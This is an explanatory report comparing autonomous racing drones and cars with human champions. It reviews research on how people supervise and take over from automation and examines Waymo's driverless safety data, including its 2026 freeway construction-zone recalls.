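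In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, policies trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, and won most often, but they failed to finish most of their races. The new policy averaged 4.96 seconds per lap and finished far more often. When identical copies of a policy raced each other, the solo-trained copies all chose the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Across all group sizes, the new policy crashed in 23% of cases and the solo-trained policies in 78%. With eight drones, twice the number used in training, the new policy completed only 56% of the distance on average.

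The researchers then raced it against Marvin Schaepper, who had also flown against Swift and was by then a five-time Swiss champion. A collision ended a competitor's race, and the completion figure is the average share of the 21 gates passed before a collision.

| Race | Races flown | Distance completed by the policy | Distance completed by Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against the clock | 13 by the policy, 10 by Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
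| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper finished ahead of an autonomous drone in only one race, after two of the three autonomous drones collided. Speed alone does not explain his losses, since his best lap in longer sessions, where he and the policy both crossed the first gate already at speed, was 5.19 seconds, compared with 5.10 for the policy.

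Geles and colleagues conclude that pressure made Schaepper take more risks, while the policy kept the same margins whether it was ahead or behind. Schaepper's comments support part of this. He said that falling behind at the start often forces a pilot to take riskier lines to catch up, and that a tight group of drones made overtaking hard to plan.

But these are nine races against one pilot. His 53% is 56 gates out of 105, and a single early crash loses a fifth of the available gates. He had two hours of practice before the recorded flights, though he knew the course from earlier studies. The machines also had much better information. A system of 42 fixed cameras measured every drone's position and speed up to 400 times a second, and each policy received its own position and those of all its rivals, even the ones behind it. Schaepper had only the picture from one forward-facing camera. The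 researchers delayed the machines' starts by 50 to 250 milliseconds to imitate human reactions, but they did not remove the larger advantage in information. The results show that a policy can learn to avoid other fast drones when it knows exactly where they are. A fair comparison of judgement would require the machines to find their rivals with their own cameras.

### When taking more risk is sensible

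Taking bigger risks when behind can be the right choice in a race. Suppose a pilot in second place has a 5% chance of winning by following safely, because the leader might crash. A harder line gives a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of staying second and a 60% chance of crashing. If only the winner gets anything, the pilot should take the harder line. If finishing second is worth half as much as winning, the pilot should stay back, because following safely is worth about 0.53 of a win (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) and the harder line about 0.35 (0.30 + 0.10 × 0.5).

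The leader's reliability matters just as much. Swift lost 8 of its 25 races through collisions, so a pilot who could stay close behind it without crashing had a reasonable chance of winning without passing it. Kim's patience against TII's drone probably worked for the same reason. The Zurich policy did not crash in any of its five duels with Schaepper, so waiting for it to make a mistake would have been close to hopeless. Schaepper's crashes may therefore have resulted from a sensible bet under the rules of racing as much as from a loss of composure. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody recorded his aims or what he thought his odds were.

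A driver on a public road who takes more risks when running late makes a bad decision, since arriving first is worth almost nothing and a crash does great harm. A policy that keeps the same margin regardless of its position would be safer there. However, that behaviour results from the rewards the researchers chose, and a different reward could produce a policy that takes more risks when it is behind.

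### Do people win by recovering better?

After the 2026 final, DroneDJ wrote that human instinct still matters "especially when things go wrong at full speed". Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, made the narrower point to Dajani that Kim had fallen during the contest and kept flying, whereas her team's drone could not recover after a crash.

There is good evidence that human pilots recover from collisions better than the autonomous drone Swift. Kaufmann and colleagues say that human pilots can hit something at full speed and, if the drone still works, go on to complete the course. The rules of Swift's races allowed this, but nobody had trained Swift to do it. A collision can leave a drone upside down, facing the wrong way and with a poor estimate of its own position, which is far from anything in a policy's usual training. A person looking at the video can find the next gate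 and start again.

Together, the results don't show that recovery usually decides who wins. Swift won 60% of its races even though the rules favoured a pilot who could recover. In 2025, three champions failed to record a time against MonoRace, despite whatever ability they had to recover. The Zurich races aren't evidence either way, because a competitor's race ended at the first collision. They show how well each competitor avoided crashes, but not what Schaepper would have done after one.

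Machines also recover well from some faults that happen before a collision. On one flight, MonoRace completed both laps although electrical interference corrupted half of its camera images. On another, with 75% of the images corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a usable picture and passed through one gate before hitting the next. It could do this because it kept predicting its own movement from its inertial sensors and a model of the drone. A human pilot whose goggles went blank would not have these inertial measurements.

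Humans therefore seem to have the advantage after a collision, and possibly after other events that the designers left out of training. This advantage may not last. The Zurich team continued the simulated run after a tenth of the collisions between drones, so that the policy could practise flying on after a light knock. Similar practice with harder crashes might give drones some of Kim's ability. Avoiding crashes would still be better than recovering from them. TII's drone lost the last heat because it hit a gate, and its inability to recover mattered only after that.

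### Racing cars

Autonomous cars have been slower to catch up with human drivers. In November 2025 the former Formula One driver Daniil Kvyat raced an autonomous car at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi. His best lap was 57.57 seconds, and the autonomous car's was about 59.15 seconds, which was 1.58 seconds, or 2.7%, slower.

It is wrong to say that AI beat Kvyat, because the autonomous car had a ten-second head start. If both had driven every lap at their best pace, he would have gained 1.58 seconds a lap and needed more than six laps to draw level. In a shorter race, the autonomous car would have finished first even though he was faster on every lap. A fair result would compare the time each took to cover the distance, which means subtracting ten seconds from the autonomous car's lead. Best laps are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on tyres, traffic and the number of attempts,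 but a head start does not affect them.

Machines surpassed the champions earlier in simulation. Gran Turismo Sophy, a policy that Sony trained by reinforcement learning for a realistic racing game, raced four of the game's best drivers in 2021. At the first event, in July, it was faster in the solo time trials but lost the team races by 86 points to 70. As in the drone contests, a faster lap did not guarantee success among other vehicles. After more training, it won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

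Sophy's success suggests that driving a car at the limit of grip is not in itself too hard for a policy. In a simulator, the physics are the same in training and in the race, and the program can crash as often as it needs to. A real car's grip changes with tyre temperature, tyre wear and the track surface, and the software can't measure the limit directly until a tyre begins to slide. If it overestimates the grip, the car will spin, which is a good reason to leave a margin below the estimated limit.

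A rough calculation shows how small that margin could be. Suppose grip limits the car everywhere, in braking and accelerating as well as in corners, and one driver uses only a fraction $k$ of it on the same path. The accelerations all shrink by $k$, so the lap takes longer by a factor of

$$\frac{T_{\text{cautious}}}{T_{\text{limit}}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The two best laps at Yas Marina give $k$ = 0.95, so a car as fast as Kvyat's would roughly match the autonomous car's time if it left 5% of its grip unused. But engine power limits a car on the straights, where leaving grip unused loses no time. If grip mattered for only half of Kvyat's lap time, the unused share would have to be about 10%. Both figures are inferred from lap times rather than measured directly, and the autonomous car may have lost some of the time by taking a worse line.

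Tyres may explain less of the difference between cars and drones than they seem to, because drones have uncertain physics too. On MonoRace's fastest flight, the forces on the drone sometimes differed from its model by more than 30%, yet it stayed in control. Its designers could prepare it by varying the simulated drone widely, and when they crashed real drones, they repaired them and flew again. A crash in a full-size racing car can end a test and cost a great deal, so engineers get fewer chances to find the car's limit.

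The human competitors also differed in what they could feel. Kvyat sat in his car and could feel it begin to slide, while drone pilots stand on the ground and feel none of the drone's accelerations. Kaufmann and colleagues list this among Swift's advantages over the pilots. Some of the autonomous drones' success may therefore come from the pilots' inability to feel how their drones are moving. One could test this by having Kvyat drive remotely using video, or by giving drone pilots a seat that moves with the drone.

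Cars may also be only a few years behind drones. The best autonomous drone of 2019 took 83% longer than a professional pilot, and Swift beat champions three years later. The 2.7% gap for cars looks small by comparison, but the last few per cent may be the hardest to close because they require driving with almost no margin for error.

### Known courses and acceptable crashes

Autonomous racing vehicles have information about the course before they race. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* says that MonoRace had no preloaded map but worked out its position from the known locations of the gates. MRS's *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by one of the competing teams, says that teams received maps of the course in advance. MonoRace did have to find its position on the map without any outside system. Its vision software also relied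 on gates being rectangular, while Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt to other shapes without training. Autonomous racing cars have run at Yas Marina and, in tests in 2026, at Imola in Italy, both permanent circuits that engineers can study beforehand.

Small differences can make a system fail even on a known course. In Abu Dhabi, a University of Illinois team installed its software on the organisers' drone, but the sensor delays varied too much and the drone crashed in a test flight (Coordinated Science Laboratory, *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*). The human champions also knew their courses, so the races are little guide to how either would handle an unfamiliar road.

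Racing also tolerates far more crashes than road driving could. Swift's 25 races covered at most 5.6 km in total, and it lost eight of them through collisions, or about one for every 700 m of flight. Swift still won more races than it lost, but a car with the same collision rate would crash several times on an ordinary commute. Better training against other drones has reduced collisions, but the Zurich policy still completed only 92% of the distance in its races with three machines and a person.

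In training, the Zurich policy lost reward for hitting a wall, a gate or another drone. Its designers also adjusted the penalty for flying close to other drones until the drone was both quick and fairly safe. A larger penalty made flight safer but slower. Because people do not walk across a drone course, the designers did not have to decide how much speed to give up to reduce a small risk of hitting a person, or teach the policy to recognise one.

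## Experiments on people who supervise automation

The champions in these races steered the whole time, but someone who supervises an automated vehicle spends most of the journey watching it operate without help, and may then have to respond correctly within seconds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are badly suited to this job and that automation makes them worse at it.

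### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they could not automate. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, with less practice for them than before. Experienced operators change a plant's output in a few smooth actions, while novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, as the crew of Air France flight 447 did in 2009, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

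Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. On manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act at once has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task."

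Her remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular practice on a simulator. Simulator practice can't cover faults that nobody has thought of. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Bainbridge's argument has only a few studies behind it, and what holds for chemical plants may not fully apply to cars. Many people who use driver assistance still drive by hand every day, so their skills may fade slowly or not at all. A road also gives them more to look at than an unchanging dial. Bainbridge described a loss of skill over months or years and a separate loss of awareness over minutes. Experimenters have mostly studied the loss of awareness, because they can test it in an afternoon.

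### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. Participants made navigation decisions for a car at five levels of automation. At the lowest level they had no help, at the middle levels they shared the decision with a computer, and at the highest the computer decided alone.

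When the computer failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They had noticed much the same facts but understood their meaning less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these people had received information passively instead of working with it. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness.

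Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten levels of automation with thirty students. The students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. There were always too many to remove, so the students needed a strategy. The levels differed in whether the student, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated options, selected one and carried it out. In half of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed the student full control for a minute at three random times. In the other half, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions about the situation.

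Students missed the most boxes when they did everything by hand, so some automation helped. They dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. When the computer also suggested strategies, they dealt with fewer, possibly because considering its suggestions overloaded them. Bainbridge describes a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

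The tasks were short, and the students knew they would soon have control again. A driver two hours into a quiet motorway journey does not expect to take over, so the loss of awareness could well be larger.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers in cars far more often. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a warning, or the first sign of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take control. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

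At 30 m/s, a car covers 82 m in 2.72 seconds. In the earlier example of a stalled lorry that comes into view 90 m ahead, a driver who took that long to respond would begin braking about 8 m from the lorry and hit it at 28 m/s. To stop in time, the driver would need a warning at least 146 m before the lorry.

The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds, or 21 m at this speed, to 19.79 seconds, or 594 m. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast people can take over from how fast they choose to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first. In the most urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds, which is still too slow for the lorry.

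Comparing conditions within the same study gives a better idea of what causes a delay. The distances assume a speed of 30 m/s.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +41 m |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | +36 m |
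| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +15 m |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | −16 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −30 m |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Older drivers have slower reflexes, but they may make up for it by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks.

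An average response time also doesn't show how many drivers respond too slowly to avoid a crash. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the group averages differed, but drivers within each group differed as well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists an experiment in which young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took an average of 3.66 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. Suppose drivers like these are travelling at 30 m/s and get a warning 7 seconds before they would hit an obstacle. They have to start braking within 4.9 seconds to stop in time, which leaves the average driver more than a second to spare. But response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and if they follow a log-normal distribution, about 15% of the drivers will brake too late to stop.

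Even this may be too optimistic, because some participants in takeover experiments never respond, and so have no takeover time to include in the averages.

### Hands on the wheel

A driver can grab the wheel without understanding the situation. Liang and colleagues note that the time people take to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between scenarios, probably because much of it is reflex. They therefore count a takeover as complete only when the driver first steers or brakes deliberately, though even a prompt, deliberate action can be a bad one.

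*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how drivers responded to either 5 or 7 seconds' warning. The participants were BMW employees in a moving simulator, travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automation was flawless and would signal if they needed to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved away, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and a warning sounded. The middle lane was free. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without the visual task or the warning.

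Drivers with 5 seconds' warning began to brake after an average of 2.06 seconds, and those with 7 seconds after 3.10. The 7-second group therefore spent about half of the extra two seconds deciding and had the other half for the manoeuvre. The 5-second group generally did worse, and three of its 15 drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash.

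Peak acceleration, which shows how violent the manoeuvres were, averaged 6.8 m/s² after automation with 5 seconds' warning, about as hard as the emergency braking in the lorry example, and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds. People who had been driving by hand reached only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² when the crash came into view at the same two distances. Drivers coming out of automation with 7 seconds were rougher than manual drivers with 5. The difference between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance, since they had only 28 drivers in total. The difference from manual driving is clearer, although it depends on 13 manual drivers and also reflects the distracting task, which the researchers chose as a worst case.

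Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations for 5 to 15 seconds of warning before a driver must take over. In the studies where they could make the comparison, the recommended warning was on average 6 seconds longer than the typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 260 m in the total of 8.65 seconds. Drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can look like a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a margin, but nobody has yet established how large that margin should be for different drivers and situations.

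A car can easily give 260 m of warning before the end of a mapped motorway, but not before a lorry that comes into view at 90 m. In that case the automation has to brake or swerve by itself, as Bainbridge advised for very fast failures. For a person driving the car remotely, each tenth of a second of transmission delay adds another 3 m at this speed, so a half-second delay would lengthen the average takeover distance from 82 m to 97 m.

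### When the person has the final say

Even with enough time, a supervisor might not improve on the machine's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The second difference, measured by Hedges' $g$, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' $g$ divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, so the shortfall was small, and it was unlikely to be due to chance.

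The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI improved on people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its answer, so the outcome depended on whether people knew when to accept that answer.

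People who supervise automation can make two opposite mistakes. One is over-reliance, which means following the machine when it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it noticed only 59% of the events, while students working without it noticed 97%. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

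The opposite mistake is unwarranted override, or rejecting the machine when it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. Like the clinicians who overruled formulas, these participants introduced more mistakes than they corrected, a net loss of four correct answers per 100 reviews.

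The same researchers used the same design for identifying birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which seems plausible. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. When identifying birds, participants usually chose the right answer if either they or the AI had it. They were barely better than chance at judging reviews alone, so they had little basis for choosing between their own opinion and the AI's.

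Telling supervisors to trust the machine makes over-reliance more likely, and warning them about its failures may lead them to interfere when it is right. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's level of confidence made a significant difference across the experiments. Giving the person and the machine the parts of the task each does best may be more promising, as Kaber and Endsley found with their coloured boxes. Only three of the 106 experiments tried this. In those three, the person and the machine together did slightly better than either alone, but the result was too uncertain to rule out that they did worse.

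Most of these experiments did not involve high-speed control. In about 85% of the comparisons, people chose from a fixed set of options, usually without a vehicle, a deadline of a few seconds or any danger. Drivers who supervise automation watch and step in occasionally instead of approving each decision. This gives them fewer chances to spoil a good decision but makes it easier to stop paying attention.

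Average accuracy may also undervalue a supervisor. Someone who prevents one disaster in 10,000 decisions would hardly change the average, even if that disaster mattered more than all the other mistakes combined. The results still give a reason to expect less from supervisors as machines improve, because a person who drives worse than the automation overall can help only by recognising the cases where it fails.

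### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported. Those takeovers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. A car at 30 m/s travels 34 m in that time. But manufacturers' test drivers are trained and expect to intervene, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a commuter who is reading messages would take over.

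*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers on public roads. Their cars controlled speed and steering while the driver was supposed to keep watching. Wang and Zhou removed the takeovers that drivers made to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light, and analysed the remaining 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system switched off. These drivers were not reacting to the system switching off, and often there may have been no warning, so takeover times measured from a warning don't describe them well.

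Taking control did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 cases, the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. For example, a car closing at 10 m/s on another car 40 m ahead has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the driver takes control but does not slow the car for 1.2 seconds, the time to collision falls to 2.8 seconds.

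People tend to step in when a gap is shrinking, and it keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect, so the shrinking gap doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. Nobody knows what the automation would have done if they had left it alone. Wang and Zhou also found that takeovers were more common when the car was closing in faster than their model of human braking predicted. Some drivers may have prevented a crash, while others may have overruled a system that was about to brake, but later than they would have.

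Cameras and sensors that monitor the driver might help with inattention. Liang and colleagues say that sensors on the steering wheel and pedals are well tested for predicting takeover time. Cameras that track the driver's eyes predict slow responses well but can fail in poor light or when their view is obstructed. Devices that measure heart rate and similar signals are still unreliable in a moving car. Even a perfect eye tracker could establish only that a driver is looking at the road, not that the driver understands what is happening there. Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment noticed the facts but understood them less well after full automation.

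The newer studies don't change the main findings that drivers differ widely and that the start of a takeover is a poor measure of safety. The road data add real traffic and real danger, but each clip lasts only 20 seconds, so the clips alone can't show how months of using automation had affected the driver.

Simulator experiments don't reproduce the danger of real driving or the months over which people use automation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond less urgently when they know they can't be hurt, which would make simulator takeover times too long. Practice has the opposite effect. In 92 of their 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and the second takeover was typically a second faster than the first. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft in which each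 participant had nine takeovers, and each warning came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started.

A commuter who uses automation for an hour every working day and gets a first urgent warning after six months will have gone about 130 hours without one, more than 500 times as long as the drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment. By then, the commuter may have stopped expecting a warning, taken up more absorbing activities and lost some skill, as Bainbridge feared. Separating these effects would require following the same drivers for months and comparing their first urgent takeover with that of people who had used the automation for only a day.

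## The record of automated systems in daily service

Automated systems in daily service face real danger over long periods, unlike systems tested in simulators. Waymo runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so its record mostly shows how the software performs without a supervisor. In aviation, a system on some fighter aircraft takes control from the pilot for a few seconds, while the collision alarm on airliners usually gives instructions that the pilots must carry out themselves.

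### What the 95% figure measures

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A crash counts, regardless of fault, if the police report lists anyone as incapacitated or killed, whether in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot.

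The counts below follow from the percentages and differences on the page. The intervals include random variation in Waymo's count but no uncertainty in the human figure.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
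| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The 95% reduction therefore depends on only three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Waymo leaves out a crash until it obtains the police report, and another three serious crashes would lower the figure to about 90%, which would still be a very large reduction. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference.

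The human rates come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also assumes that human drivers fail to report 32% of crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the expected number of these crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows do not include this correction.

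The human crash rates exclude freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, but does not state on its page whether the 271.3 million miles include them. If they do, the comparison is slightly too favourable to Waymo, because freeways are safer per mile. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) reprints a company article that puts the human rate of fatal crashes 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. If a tenth of Waymo's miles were on freeways and serious crashes followed the same ratio, the expected number would fall from 58 to about 55, which hardly changes the result. The bigger limitation is that the 95% figure provides almost no evidence of how safely Waymo drives on freeways.

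Waymo's advantage also varies widely by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo car is usually the one in front.

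### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, again excluding freeways. The researchers also read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

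Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that result comes from two crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval for the rate ratio (0.35 to 1.03) includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over the driver behind. An automated car might even make being hit from behind more likely by braking abruptly. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this in crash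 reports from all the operators. In rear-end crashes, the automated cars were stationary at impact about as often as human-driven cars, which doesn't support the idea but doesn't rule it out.

The IIHS method requires judgement about crash descriptions that the operators write. Jang used a language model to read these descriptions and found that they often leave out important facts. In 20 of 112 crashes where the accompanying form recorded an airbag deployment, the description did not mention it and the model judged the crash too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, but they had no similar safeguard against other omissions.

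### Empty cars, slow roads and drunk drivers

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

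In response to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the improvement, Waymo says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is, because nobody publishes the miles driven with and without passengers.

Waymo's cars and the human drivers also used different roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the speed limit was missing from the records for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Weighting the human rates by district removes part of this difference, but two streets in the same district can differ greatly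 in risk.

Waymo's cars are at a disadvantage because the share of their driving done overnight is about four times that of human drivers. Awan describes a comparison over 127 million miles that matched place, day and hour. Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, and 189 of the avoided crashes would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am, when many people on the road are tired or have been drinking.

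Much of the reduction may therefore come from comparing the software with drivers who are drunk or inattentive. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because those drivers are on its roads. But it doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo tests its cars in simulation against a model of such a driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

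There is better evidence on whether newer cars explain Waymo's safety record. Its data page describes a study of insurance claims, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Modern safety equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

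### What a crash report leaves out

American operators of automated vehicles have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) but don't have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Most other companies don't, so 50 crashes could be a good record or a terrible one for them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that the current system cannot support continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

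The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Operators previously had to report any damage. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that operators must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, they must report it only if a single vehicle was involved or the automated vehicle struck something, so a light knock from another car can go unreported. No data on human drivers' crashes are collected under this rule, so Waymo stopped comparing minor crashes. A fall in the raw number of reports after June 2025 could be due entirely to the new rule.

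A crash rate can double depending on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also has one crash in 100 miles has done as well as the human drivers, but it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

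The largest omission from the crash count is dangerous or disruptive behaviour that causes no crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or driving through a closed lane. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) notes that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to some passengers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Five months later, its cars began driving into closed construction zones. The Washington Times (2026), citing the regulator's report, lists one entry near Phoenix on 11 April, five more on 19 April, and seven cars driving between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on 18 May.

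Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. The first explanation resembles a planner with badly set penalties. If entering a closed lane is penalised too lightly compared with moving close to other traffic, the planner will choose the closed lane even when it has recognised the construction zone.

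In November Waymo announced two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 times that the company's cars entered closed freeway lanes. The recall reported no collisions or injuries. One car had also tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and the company paused its freeway service nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the recalls followed within days.

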